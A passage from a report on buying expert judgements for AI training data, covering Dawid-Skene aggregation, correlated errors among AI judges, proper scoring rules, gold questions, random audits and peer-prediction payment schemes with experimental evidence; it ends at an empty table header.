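3. Use these rates to work out the probability that each answer is sound, giving more weight to the doctors who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now counting each answer as partly sound and partly unsound according to its probability, until the numbers stop changing.

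The third step is Bayes' rule. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the general formula, which for three doctors comes to

P(sound | reports) = π s₁s₂s₃ / [π s₁s₂s₃ + (1 − π) u₁u₂u₃].

Here π is the share of sound answers, s₁ is the probability of the first doctor's report if the answer is sound, and u₁ is the probability of that report if the answer is unsound.

Suppose half of the answers are sound, doctors A and B are right 60% of the time, and doctor C is right 90% of the time. A and B approve an answer and C rejects it. The probability that an answer is sound and gets these votes is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.018, and the probability that it is unsound and gets them is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.072. A majority vote would approve the answer, although the probability that it is sound is 0.018/0.090, or 20%.

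This can seem circular, since nobody told the buyer that C was the good doctor. The information comes from the pattern of agreement. If sound and unsound answers are equally common, and each doctor errs equally often on both, then two doctors with accuracies p and q satisfy

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

A and B agree on 52% of answers, but each agrees with C on 58%. Solving the equations for these three agreement rates gives (2p − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16/0.04 = 0.64, where p is C's accuracy, so C is right 90% of the time. An accuracy of 10% would fit equally well, so the buyer has to assume that the experts are right more often than not.

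Dawid and Skene's method can be much more accurate than a majority vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated annotators who made different errors on different kinds of item, with three labels per item. The method recovered 88% of the correct labels, while majority voting recovered 79%.

### Three experts from one school

All of this rests on the running example's assumption that errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this the key assumption, and experts who trained together may well violate it.

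In an extreme case, three doctors are each right 75% of the time, but A and B trained together and always give the same verdict, right or wrong. They agree with each other on 100% of answers, and each agrees with C on 62.5%. From these numbers, the formula estimates an accuracy of 100% for A and B and 62.5% for C, because it counts agreement that comes from shared training as evidence of accuracy. C is right half of the time when disagreeing with A and B, but the method counts every such disagreement as C's error. More data will not help, because these wrong estimates fit the reports perfectly.

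Shared mistakes also inflate confidence in a unanimous verdict. In the running example, if three doctors who make mistakes independently all approve an answer, the probability that it is sound rises to about 98%. If all three always make the same mistakes, their approval is no stronger evidence than one doctor's, and the probability is 78%.

Most real cases lie in between. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026) uses a simple formula for that smaller number:

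effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Three colleagues with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5 independent experts.

The best recent measurements are of AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, making them equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they were independent. Using judges from different model families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors, and its panel of ten was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

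Human specialists may be more independent than this. Kim and colleagues compared criticisms of the same paper and found that those from two human reviewers matched in 3.4% of pairs, while those from two different AI models matched in 20.9%. But reviewers who notice different problems may still make the same mistakes. To measure how correlated physicians' errors are, a buyer would need the missing answer key.

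Medical statisticians face the same problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests without a definitive test for comparison. In the simulations of *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming that tests err independently biased the estimates of accuracy, but this approach was still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends using knowledge of how the tests work to decide beforehand which ones are likely to err together. Similarly, a buyer of expert judgement could record where each expert trained and have experts from different schools judge each item.

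### Mistakes and rival standards

Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that every item has one correct answer. That assumption is doubtful for the psychiatrists' ratings in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*. When rating whether a reply made the AI's limits clear, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2 out of 5. This psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that a colleague scored 4.

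Interviews explained the gap. The stricter psychiatrist wanted the model to tell users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one accepted replies that suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Each applied a defensible standard consistently, so averaging a 4 and a 2 to get a 3 produces a score that represents neither view.

The Thai examiners' disagreement was also concentrated, in their case on one question. The official marking rules were sufficient for marking ten of the 15 essays, and alpha on those was 0.75. The other five essays answered a question for which the rules did not specify how to mark an answer that reached the correct conclusion but omitted the decisive section of the statute. Two examiners gave the contested answers 6 to 8 marks and the third gave them 1 or 2. Without a rule for such answers, there is no basis for calling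 the third examiner mistaken.

But a person can make the same mistake every time, so a consistent difference between experts isn't necessarily a legitimate one. A better test is whether the difference remains after the experts hear each other's reasons. A doctor who overlooked a drug interaction will probably change her verdict when a colleague points it out. An explanation would not change the strict psychiatrist's verdict, because that psychiatrist had already considered the other view's merits and wanted something different from the model. A buyer should therefore collect reasons along with scores, at least for the items on which experts disagree.

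Experts sometimes disagree because they fill in missing facts differently, not because one of them is mistaken or their standards differ. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Supplying the missing facts is therefore the most promising way to reduce disagreement, but the gain would be modest, since missing context and ambiguity explain only about 3% of the variation. Most of the remaining variation is specific to the case and unexplained. Some of it may come from physicians who would grade the same case differently a second time, but this can't be checked because no physician in the data graded the same case twice.

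### What a majority vote removes

Majority voting improves accuracy when errors are independent. With three doctors from the running example, it raises accuracy from 75% to 84%. In 14 of every 100 answers, two doctors are wrong and the third is right. These cases make up 89% of the majority's errors, so when the majority is wrong, the buyer has usually paid for a correct verdict and discarded it.

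Losing a dissenting vote matters most when the dissenter is the only one to notice a danger, because training on the majority label then teaches the model that the dangerous answer is good. An expert who is paid for agreement may not dissent at all. Keeping every vote preserves the information but does not show which dissenters are right. Asking experts to predict their colleagues' answers can sometimes show this.

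When the minority holds a legitimate view, a majority vote leaves no record that the question was open. AI judges can make that loss permanent. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave the same essays to 26 AI judges. On the contested answers, 22 gave marks in or near the range of the two-examiner majority, and none of the 26 reproduced the third examiner's reading. A developer who chooses the AI judge that agrees best with a panel will tend to reject any judge that shares the minority's view, and may then mistake the resulting consensus for reliability.

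### Credentials and pay

Suppliers charge more for specialists, so it matters whether experts make better judgements when the items match their expertise more closely. In the largest test, on HealthBench, Borgohain and Mariathas detected no effect on disagreement when physicians graded cases within their own specialty. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians changed the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

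This null result is weak evidence against specialisation. Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases the physician usually graded, and they acknowledge that they could have missed a real effect. They also measured disagreement rather than accuracy, and a cardiologist who spots an error that a family doctor misses adds to disagreement by being more accurate.

Contested items make the problem worse. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared three radiologists with the majority view of five others who had already labelled the same chest X-rays. The three matched the majority 95% of the time when the five were nearly unanimous, but only 63% of the time when the five split three to two. Random guessing would have matched it 50% of the time. Researchers who include many such contested items can easily conclude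 that experts are no better than novices. To test credentials fairly, a buyer should look separately at the items on which well-qualified people agree.

Some evidence, mostly anecdotal, suggests that narrow expertise matters. An AI reviewer in the study by Kim and colleagues criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail to reproduce its analysis. The criticism was factually accurate, but a specialist rejected it as irrelevant because the collaboration at CERN keeps that material internally. A scientist from another field could easily have approved it. The specialists made 54 comments about AI criticisms that, like this one, ignored the norms of a subfield.

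There is even less evidence on pay. None of these studies varied what the experts earned, so they cannot show whether a doctor at $180 an hour judges better than one at $60. GDPval's experts were "well compensated" and its graders still agreed only 71% of the time, but it had no lower-paid group for comparison. Higher pay may attract better people, but a higher flat fee gives them no more reason to read carefully.

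## Scoring rules, hidden test questions and random audits

A buyer who can establish the truth about even a few items, for instance by paying for full patent searches, can give experts a reason to read carefully by tying part of their pay to their accuracy on those items.

### Paying for an honest probability

Instead of a bare approval, the buyer can ask a doctor for the probability q that the answer is sound, and pay by a proper scoring rule, under which her true probability maximises her expected pay. Let x be 1 if the answer turns out to be sound and 0 if it does not. The two best-known rules are:

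- quadratic: score = 1 − (x − q)²
- logarithmic: score = ln q if the answer is sound, ln(1 − q) if it is unsound

Suppose the buyer pays $100 times the quadratic score, and the doctor believes that the answer is sound with probability 0.7. Her expected score is

0.7 × [1 − (1 − q)²] + 0.3 × [1 − q²] = 0.3 + 1.4q − q² = 0.79 − (q − 0.7)².

The term (q − 0.7)² is zero when she reports 0.7 and positive for any other report, so she does best by reporting honestly. That earns her $79 on average, compared with $75 for reporting 50% and $70 for claiming certainty. By the same algebra, reporting q when she believes p always lowers her expected score by (q − p)². Small lies therefore cost her little. A report that is ten percentage points off reduces her expected pay by $1 out of $100.

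Some sensible-looking formulas lack this property. If the buyer paid $100 × q for a sound answer and $100 × (1 − q) for an unsound one, the doctor's expected pay would be $30 + $40q, which is highest when the doctor claims certainty (q = 1).

The logarithmic rule is also proper. Her expected score peaks at q = 0.7, the only point where its slope, 0.7/q − 0.3/(1 − q), is zero. But this score has no lower limit, as Healy points out in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides updated in 2026. At $100 per unit, a doctor who gives a 1% chance to an answer that proves sound would owe the buyer $461. The quadratic score stays between 0 and 1, so it suits a buyer who cannot charge experts.

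Honesty remains optimal if the buyer checks only a random fraction of the reports. Let a be the chance of a check, and suppose unchecked reports earn a fixed fee. Then

expected pay = a × (expected score) + (1 − a) × (fixed fee).

The chance of a check, q, affects the doctor's expected score but not her best report, which is the same whether the buyer checks every item or one in a hundred. This holds only if she cannot tell which items the buyer will check and her report does not affect the chance of a check. Suppose a buyer audits only approvals, to keep bad answers out of the training data, and pays a bonus for each audited verdict that is correct. A rejection can then never earn a bonus, so the doctor does best to approve even answers she thinks are probably unsound.

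### The price of rare audits

Reporting a belief honestly takes no work, but forming a good one does. Suppose careful reading raises a doctor's accuracy on yes-or-no verdicts from 50% to 75% and costs her $20 worth of time. The buyer audits 10% of items and pays a bonus B for each audited verdict that is correct. Careful reading is worth her while if

0.1 × 0.25 × B ≥ $20,

which gives a bonus of at least $800. The bonus is this large because careful reading changes what she earns on only one item in forty.

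She receives the bonus on 7.5% of items, so it costs the buyer $60 per item on average. Making audits rarer does not change that average, but it makes her income much less predictable:

| Share of items audited | Bonus per correct audited verdict | Expected bonuses on 100 careful verdicts | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 | $6,000 | $346 |
| 10% | $800 | $6,000 | $1,095 |
| 1% | $8,000 | $6,000 | $3,464 |

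With one audit per hundred items, a quarter of careful doctors would earn no bonus, and half of the careless ones would collect $8,000. A doctor who dislikes risk values such a gamble at less than its average payout, so the buyer would have to raise the bonus further or audit more often.

Fines would make the scheme much cheaper. If the buyer paid $400 for a correct audited verdict and charged $400 for a wrong one, a careful doctor would expect $20 per item and a careless one nothing. The incentive to read carefully would be the same as before, but the buyer would pay $20 per item instead of $60. The ban on negative pay therefore costs the buyer $40 per item, the same amount a careless doctor can expect to earn by guessing under the bonus scheme. A buyer can recover some of this by lowering the flat fee, but only as far as minimum-wage law and competing employers allow.

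Motivating effort costs the buyer even more when she asks for probabilities instead of verdicts, at least under the quadratic rule. A doctor who reads nothing can report 50% every time and be certain of scoring 0.75. In the running example, careful reading raises the doctor's expected score only to about 0.81. With 10% of items audited, the buyer would have to pay about $3,170 for a perfect score to cover the $20 that careful reading costs the doctor, and would spend an average of about $258 per item. A buyer who mainly worries about laziness should probably ask for verdicts.

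### Gold questions

Every audit takes a trusted reviewer's time. A gold question takes less of that time, because the buyer establishes its answer once and can then hide the question among the tasks of hundreds of experts. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models how a company might use gold questions to set pay. The annotator chooses a commitment level between 0 and 1. In one version of the model, this is the probability that she judges an item attentively instead of picking at random. The company cannot see her commitment, so it estimates it from her answers to n gold questions. It pays a base wage, plus a bonus if the estimate passes a test. The model assumes that she dislikes risk and that her pay has a floor and a ceiling.

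Adding gold questions helps less than ordinary statistics would suggest. If the expert's effort were fixed, the role of luck in passing the test would shrink exponentially with the number of gold questions, n. But once the test is precise, she can cut her effort until she only just passes. Liu and colleagues prove that the company's loss from not seeing her effort shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). By that formula, increasing the number of gold questions from 25 to 100 removes about 58% of the loss.

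Liu and colleagues say a good gold question has a definite answer and looks like the ordinary items. If attentive people split evenly on a question, a wrong answer doesn't indicate how much effort someone made. If the question looks unusual, people may treat it differently from the rest. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, because annotators can more easily game a small set. To find candidates, they run a reward model over the unlabelled comparisons and keep those where it is most confident which answer people would prefer. On most of the six datasets they tried, when they took the tenth of comparisons where the model was most confident, it agreed with the human label on more than 90% of them. They suggest that human experts then screen the candidates.

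They tested this on 90 annotators recruited through Prolific. Some gold questions were ordinary-looking comparisons chosen by the reward model, and others were attention checks with an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who answered every gold question correctly were more accurate on the remaining items than those who missed at least one, and the gap was larger when the gold questions were ordinary-looking comparisons. Gold questions can therefore help a buyer sort annotators, but this comparison cannot show that the bonus made anyone work harder.

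Experts may learn to recognise gold questions, since the same items keep returning and contractors on a project often share a Slack channel. An item can also stand out because it is unusually clear-cut. If gold questions made up a tenth of the items, an expert who could spot all of them would earn the full bonus for a tenth of the work.

A second difficulty is that questions with certain answers can be too obvious. The bonus must be larger when careful reading improves accuracy only slightly. Suppose a doctor who skims an obvious item is right 90% of the time and one who reads it carefully is right 98% of the time. With 10% of items checked, the bonus would have to rise from $800 to $2,500. The best gold question is one whose answer is certain but not obvious, such as a fluent medical answer with a dosing error in its fourth paragraph.

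Even a well-made gold question doesn't test the skill the buyer most needs, which is judging contested cases. The radiologists who nearly always matched the majority on clear chest X-rays did far worse on contested ones, so a perfect record on clear cases is weak evidence of skill on contested ones. Using a reward model to select the gold questions makes this worse, because it picks the comparisons on which the developer least needs an expert. If the reward model is wrong with high confidence and the human screeners miss the error, the buyer penalises the experts who were right.

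### A few trusted checks or many colleagues

Random audits of ordinary items include hard ones, and experts cannot tell in advance which items will be audited. However, audits take up the reviewer's time. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) show in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that trying to save this time by paying experts for agreement with colleagues on unaudited items can increase the number of audits a buyer needs.

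Gao and colleagues start from the fact that anyone can see some features of an item without effort. A student grading an essay notices its length and formatting before reading a word. If all the graders report on those features, they agree perfectly. If a payment rule uses only the reports and doesn't require the buyer to know how signals are distributed, it cannot distinguish this agreement from agreement about quality. Gao and colleagues prove that for any such rule there are situations in which everyone earns more by reporting the shallow feature than by working honestly.

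They then add audits to both schemes. In the simple scheme, unaudited items earn a flat fee. In the running example, with an $800 bonus, auditing 10% of items is enough to make careful work worthwhile, whatever the other doctors do.

Now suppose that unaudited items instead pay $50 whenever a doctor's verdict matches a colleague's, and that her colleagues have fallen into the habit of approving long answers and rejecting short ones. Half of the answers are long, and length has nothing to do with soundness. If she follows the habit she always matches. If she reads carefully she matches half the time, which costs her $25 per unaudited item on top of the $20 worth of effort. For an audit rate a, careful reading pays only if

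a × $800 × 0.25 − $20 ≥ (1 − a) × $25,

so the buyer has to audit 20% of items, twice as many as with the flat fee. A buyer might settle for less and ask only that universal careful reading pay better than universal skimming. Careful doctors match each other 63% of the time, so this still takes an audit rate of about 18%.

The result holds for more refined forms of peer prediction than matching a single colleague. Gao and colleagues prove it for schemes from a dozen papers, including Dasgupta and Ghosh's, though schemes that ask people to predict others' reports must meet a mild technical condition. The flat-fee scheme also gives the stronger guarantee, because it makes honest work a dominant strategy. Gao and colleagues report that a peer-grading system of this kind worked well over three years in a large class.

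The proof relies on assumptions that fit students better than physicians. It assumes that graders are indifferent to risk and that the buyer is indifferent to the total paid out, which is reasonable when the reward is a grade or a badge, but not when it is $800. It also assumes that graders share a signal that takes no effort to observe and use one strategy for every item. If answers about chest pain had no superficial feature that doctors could coordinate on, the case against peer prediction would be weaker. The comparison also sets a high standard, because it requires honest work to pay everyone at least as well as any other equilibrium. A buyer who accepts honesty as one equilibrium among several may need no audits.

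The most important assumption is that trusted reviewers exist and that their verdicts, though noisy, are unbiased. This is plausible for a patent search but fails for the psychiatrists who held rival standards for a chatbot's replies. If the strict psychiatrist did the auditing, the lenient one would earn the bonus by reporting the strict one's view.

### Forecasting one researcher's verdicts

Paying people to match a trusted reviewer amounts to paying them to forecast what the reviewer will conclude. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a small project that did this openly. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking the factual claims in books, picked ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution. One was that Britain's legal climate before industrialisation favoured industry more than continental Europe's did. Forecasters predicted how credible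 she would find each claim after investigating it. She then spent six hours investigating eight of the ten, chosen at random. The forecasters did not know which claims would be chosen, so they had reason to take all of them seriously.

The project scored the forecasts with a logarithmic rule. Nineteen people recruited through forecasting and effective-altruism circles had a combined score of about −0.5, roughly what someone gets for giving a 70% chance to a yes-or-no event that then happens. A group of ordinary online workers scored about −4, roughly what someone gets for giving such an event a 5% chance. Van Nostrand's first guesses, made after three minutes per claim, scored no better than the online workers' forecasts. The comparison between the two groups is not entirely fair, because the online workers did not know whose verdict they were predicting.

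The better group's forecasts were informative, but money spent on them yielded about 72% as much information as the same amount spent on Van Nostrand directly. The online workers' forecasts had negative value. The case for the method is that it can scale without taking more of her time. With the same six hours from her, the project could have asked for forecasts on a hundred claims, as long as it raised the rewards to match.

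The experiment did not test that case, because she checked 80% of the claims, far more than a buyer with thousands of items could afford to check. She also read the forecasters' sources and arguments, with their predictions removed, before reaching her verdicts, so the forecasters may have influenced the answers used to score them. A forecaster who knew about one of her blind spots would have earned more by predicting her mistaken verdict than by giving the right answer. Other schemes use a crowd's verdict instead of a single evaluator's, or use surrogate scoring rules, which correct statistically for the noise in colleagues' reports.

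### Do people respond to scoring rules as the theory predicts?

The proof that honesty pays assumes that an expert cares only about her average earnings. An expert who dislikes risk has a reason to move her report towards 50%, where the quadratic rule pays $75 whether or not the answer is sound. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013), Hossain and Okui proposed paying in chances of winning a fixed prize instead. Because there is only one prize to win or lose, even a cautious expert should maximise her chance of winning it, which she does by reporting honestly.

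In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested this rule on students at the University of Pittsburgh. The students knew the exact probability that a computer had picked a red urn, for example 80%, and only had to report it. An honest report gave the best chance of an $8 prize, and the students were told this in the instructions. When the screen also showed the odds attached to each possible report, 41.5% of reports were false, compared with 21.7% when it didn't. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning brought the rate to 32.5%.

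The incentives explain why the false reports leaned towards 50%. A student who reports 80% wins with a chance of 96% if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes those chances to 91% and 51%. The change looks attractive, but if the chance of red is 80%, it lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%. One student wrote that leaving every report at 50% guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize. Students who disliked risk did not misreport more than others, so risk aversion, the problem the binarized rule was designed to solve, did not explain its failure. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa confirmed the lean towards the centre in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, but they reanalysed the original data rather than repeating the experiment.

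Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, disagree that people respond to the binarized rule by misreporting. They had pairs of students agree on a single report by text chat and searched the messages for plans to manipulate the report. Of about 60 pairs who used the binarized rule, at most two discussed reporting something other than what they believed. When 12 of 20 marbles were red, 96.6% of students working alone under the rule correctly reported 60%, compared with 92.1% of those who saw no payment details. A follow-up with about 500 American adults on Prolific did not reproduce the Pittsburgh result either.

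Healy suspects the explanation is the Pittsburgh screen, where students clicked on a slider and the displayed odds changed with every move. Distraction by the changing odds is more plausible than the slider itself, which cannot be the whole explanation because students who saw no odds also used it and made half as many false reports. Healy also reports preliminary results for the improper linear rule, under which a profit-seeking person should always report 0% or 100%, but hardly anyone did. If people report honestly even when lying would earn them more, their honesty under a proper rule is poor evidence that the rule caused it.

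Two other online experiments suggest that scoring rules add little when the belief is easy to form. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021) found no difference in average accuracy between the binarized rule and a flat fee when people reported probabilities they had been given. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) found that the rule took more time and produced larger errors than simply asking. However, Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which incentives improved reports.

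These experiments mostly test whether people will repeat a number they already know. None resembles an oncologist spending an hour on a treatment plan, where the buyer's main worry is whether the oncologist will do the reading. Healy and Kagel's results hint that this difference matters, since students who saw no payment details did as well as the others on easy questions but worst on hard ones.

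The two sides give similar advice to buyers who do use a scoring rule. The Pittsburgh students were most truthful when they were told that honesty maximised their chances and could ask for the formula, which only one of 60 did. Healy would explain the payment rule in the instructions and keep it off the screen where people enter their answers.

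## Paying experts for matching each other on a single question

A buyer who has no trusted reviewer can pay experts when their verdicts match, a rule known as output agreement. Its best-known use is the ESP game of 2004, in which two strangers saw the same picture, typed words to describe it and scored points when they typed the same one. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, credit the game with labeling more than a hundred million images.

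### Why matching punishes rare knowledge

Many of those labels were generic. According to *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (2016), players typed the most common words for a picture even when these described it poorly. An example from Lehmann shows why. A player recognises the animal in a picture as an Iberian lynx. Suppose she expects 5% of other players to write "Iberian lynx" and 80% to write "lynx". If a match pays $10, the precise answer earns her $0.50 on average and the vague one $8. A buyer who hired her for her expertise would then get a label that almost anyone could have supplied.

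The ESP game's designers banned some words for each picture, which forced players to look for others. A buyer of medical verdicts can't ban answers this way, because they need both "approve" and "reject".

Waggoner and Chen prove that output agreement always has an equilibrium in which people report only their common knowledge, meaning what they all know, all know that the others know, and so on. They also prove that no payment rule can guarantee anything more precise unless the buyer can assume something about how the experts' information is related.

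Paying for agreement can even suppress a fact that both experts know. Waggoner and Chen's abstract example translates easily to medicine. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are safe, 35% contain a danger that only a consultant recognises, and 25% contain a danger that a general practitioner (GP) recognises too. The consultant cannot tell which dangers the GP will miss. An honest GP approves any answer in which they see no danger, because it is slightly more likely to be safe than not. When the consultant finds a danger, the GP will miss it 58% of the time (35/60), so the consultant approves the answer to match the GP. Once the consultant approves everything, the GP does best to approve everything too, including the quarter of answers that both know to be dangerous.

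### When a match does reward honesty

According to *Peer Truth Serum* (2017), honest reports earn the most on average under output agreement if each person, whatever she has observed, thinks a colleague is more likely to have observed the same thing than anything else. For example, if she puts the chance of a shared observation at 0.7, an honest report earns 70% of the prize on average and a lie earns 30%. The buyer does not need to know anyone's exact beliefs.

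The running example meets this condition. A doctor who finds an answer sound thinks there is a 59% chance that an honest colleague will approve it, and one who finds it unsound thinks there is a 66% chance that the colleague will reject it.

But the condition can fail when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose the model improves until 85% of its answers are sound, while the doctors' skill stays the same. A doctor who finds an answer unsound now sees a 54% chance that a colleague will approve it, so she expects to earn more by approving it herself. The buyer loses useful information, because her honest rejection would have raised the probability that the answer is unsound from 15% to 32%. As models get better, paying experts for matching gives them less reason to report the remaining errors.

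Another problem is that experts' opinions are finer than yes or no. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) models experts who privately score each item on a continuous scale and approve it if the score is above a mark set by the buyer. In the paper's main example, the average score is zero. If the buyer sets a slightly strict mark of 0.1, an expert whose score is 0.11 should approve, but she expects a colleague's score to exceed the mark only 48% of the time, so she rejects. When enough borderline experts do this, the effective mark rises to, say, 0.13, and experts just above the new mark face the same choice. Over time, everyone comes to reject everything. A lenient mark drifts down instead, until everyone approves everything.

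This drift is a theoretical prediction and would occur only if experts kept adjusting to each other. Still, the prediction suggests that a buyer who wants a strict safety standard should not try to enforce it by paying for matches.

### Turning a report into a prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) proposed the original peer-prediction rule in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* to remove this bias towards the expected answer. They had in mind cases such as a customer who has a bad experience with an eBay seller with an excellent record, and who will not report it if paid for agreeing with other customers.

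Under their rule, a doctor reports "approve" or "reject". The buyer uses that report to calculate the probability that a second doctor will approve. The buyer then pays the first doctor by a proper scoring rule, which scores that probability against the second doctor's actual report.

When 85% of answers are sound, the buyer treats a doctor's approval as a prediction that the second doctor has a 68% chance of approving, and a rejection as a prediction that the chance is 54%. Even a doctor who rejects an answer is therefore scored on a prediction that her colleague will more likely than not approve it. If the buyer pays $100 times the quadratic score, a doctor who finds an answer unsound expects $75.16 for rejecting it and $73.31 for approving it. She doesn't have to calculate anything, but she has to trust the buyer's calculation and expect her colleague to be honest.

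The rule could in principle solve the lynx problem too. If the buyer knew how often other people write "lynx" when a specialist sees an Iberian lynx, the buyer could convert the specialist's precise label into a prediction of what others will write and reward her for that prediction.

When only two reports are possible, a buyer can get the same effect by paying different amounts for different matches. Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, give the example of a plumber who satisfies about three quarters of customers. A customer earns $2.62 for a complaint that matches another customer's complaint, and $1.54 for matching praise. The higher payment for complaints offsets their rarity, so a customer expects to earn about $1 more by reporting honestly than by lying, whatever service she received.

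### What the buyer must know

To set these payments, the buyer needs to know:

- what share of the items is good
- how often experts approve good items and bad ones, separately for groups with different standards
- whether the experts hold the same beliefs about those figures
- whether an expert knows anything about her colleague's likely report beyond what her own verdict conveys
- how much the experts dislike risk

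If the buyer misjudges the share of answers that are sound, the rule can reward lying. Suppose the buyer believes that 85% are sound and pays $10 for a matching approval and $16 for a matching rejection. If that is correct, a doctor does best by answering honestly. But if only half are sound, a doctor who finds an answer sound can expect to earn $5.89 by approving it and $6.58 by rejecting it.

Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the figures from past ratings. They would also let experts state their own beliefs about the figures, preferably before seeing the item. Past ratings are useful for a restaurant guide, but a developer judging a new model has ratings only of earlier models, whose error rates may have been quite different.

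The fourth requirement is the hardest to meet with specialists. Suppose a doctor spots a subtle dosing error. She knows the answer is unsound, but she also expects a colleague to miss the error and approve with, say, 60% probability. In the running example, where half of the answers are sound, the buyer converts her approval into a 59% prediction that the colleague will approve, and her rejection into a 34% prediction. Approving is much closer to what she expects, so it earns her about $7 more on average per $100 of the quadratic score. Miller and colleagues compare experts in this position to "Yes Men", who tell the boss partly what they think the boss already believes. They recommend asking about several separate aspects of an item, so that an expert has no unreported information that would help predict her colleague's answers. To catch the dosing error this way, the buyer would have to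 think of asking about doses.

Payments for matching must be large to make careful work worthwhile. Miller and colleagues show that multiplying every payment by the same number strengthens the incentive to work without weakening the incentive for honesty. But in the running example, a careful doctor matches a careful colleague 63% of the time, and a doctor who rejects everything unread matches 55% of the time. If careful reading takes $20 worth of time, this 8-point difference means that a match must pay $250, and the buyer spends an average of $157.50 per item. Paying $176 for a matching approval and $144 for a matching rejection lowers the average to about $99, the minimum for matching in this example. Auditing a tenth of the items, with an average bonus of $60 per item, is still cheaper if an audit costs less than about $390.

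### When everyone gives the same answer

Even a buyer who knows all the right figures faces the problem of uninformative equilibria. Suppose doctors in the running example earn $1.50 when their verdict matches a colleague's and $0.10 when it does not. Honest doctors match 63% of the time, so each expects

0.63 × $1.50 + 0.37 × $0.10 = $0.98.

If all of them always approve, each gets $1.50 without reading anything.

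Jurca and Faltings proved that if a buyer asks a single yes-or-no question and compares each report with only one other, any payment rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has a dishonest equilibrium that pays more. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* describes the better-paid equilibrium as uninformative. It pays more because honest experts sometimes disagree, so their reports predict each other less well than identical reports do.

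Comparing each report with several others gives the buyer more control. Jurca and Faltings propose paying most for a report that matches all but one of the others, so that unanimous groups earn less than honest ones. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) proves that for yes-or-no questions, a modified rule can generally make honesty pay more than every other equilibrium. Both methods require the buyer to know the experts' shared beliefs. According to *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, no rule can do without this knowledge and always make honesty pay more than a scheme in which everyone swaps the labels, approving what looks unsound and rejecting what looks sound. Such a swap would take extreme coordination, so it is a much smaller practical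 worry than blanket approval.

Research on paying for simple agreement continues. *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification* (2026) treats the sizes of the reward and penalty as adjustable, but concedes that agreement-based rewards can permit behaviour that conveys little information. A more promising repair, covered in a later section, uses several questions at once.

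### The candy game

Miller and colleagues hoped that people would answer honestly anyway, either because they could not easily coordinate on anything else or because they preferred to be truthful. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this with the first controlled experiment on how people play a peer-prediction game. The players were 1,988 American workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who played 861 games.

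Each player took the role of a child trick-or-treating. The children visit a house that is equally likely to be type A or type B. Type A gives M&M's 20% of the time and type B 70% of the time, and both give gummy bears otherwise. Each child secretly receives one sweet. A clown then asks each child which sweet they got and pays them based on what all the children claim. The probabilities are the same as in the running example, with M&M's in place of approvals.

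Players read in the instructions that they could claim either sweet and that the clown could not check. They had to pass a quiz before starting. They then played 20 or 30 rounds with the same group. They could not talk, but they could see a summary of the others' earlier claims. Each received $1 plus a bonus equal to their average reward per round.

Gao and colleagues tried four payment rules. The first two compared each player's claim with one other player's. One paid $1.50 if both claimed M&M's and $1.20 if both claimed gummy bears, while the other paid $1.50 for either match. The last two rules compared each claim with those of all three other players. One paid each player $0.80 if all four agreed, but a player who differed from the other three got $0.90, so unanimity was not an equilibrium. Under the other, unanimity was an equilibrium but paid only $0.15. In a control condition, people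 played alone for a flat $0.90 a round.

| Payment rule | Pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Games settling on uninformative claims | Games settling on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
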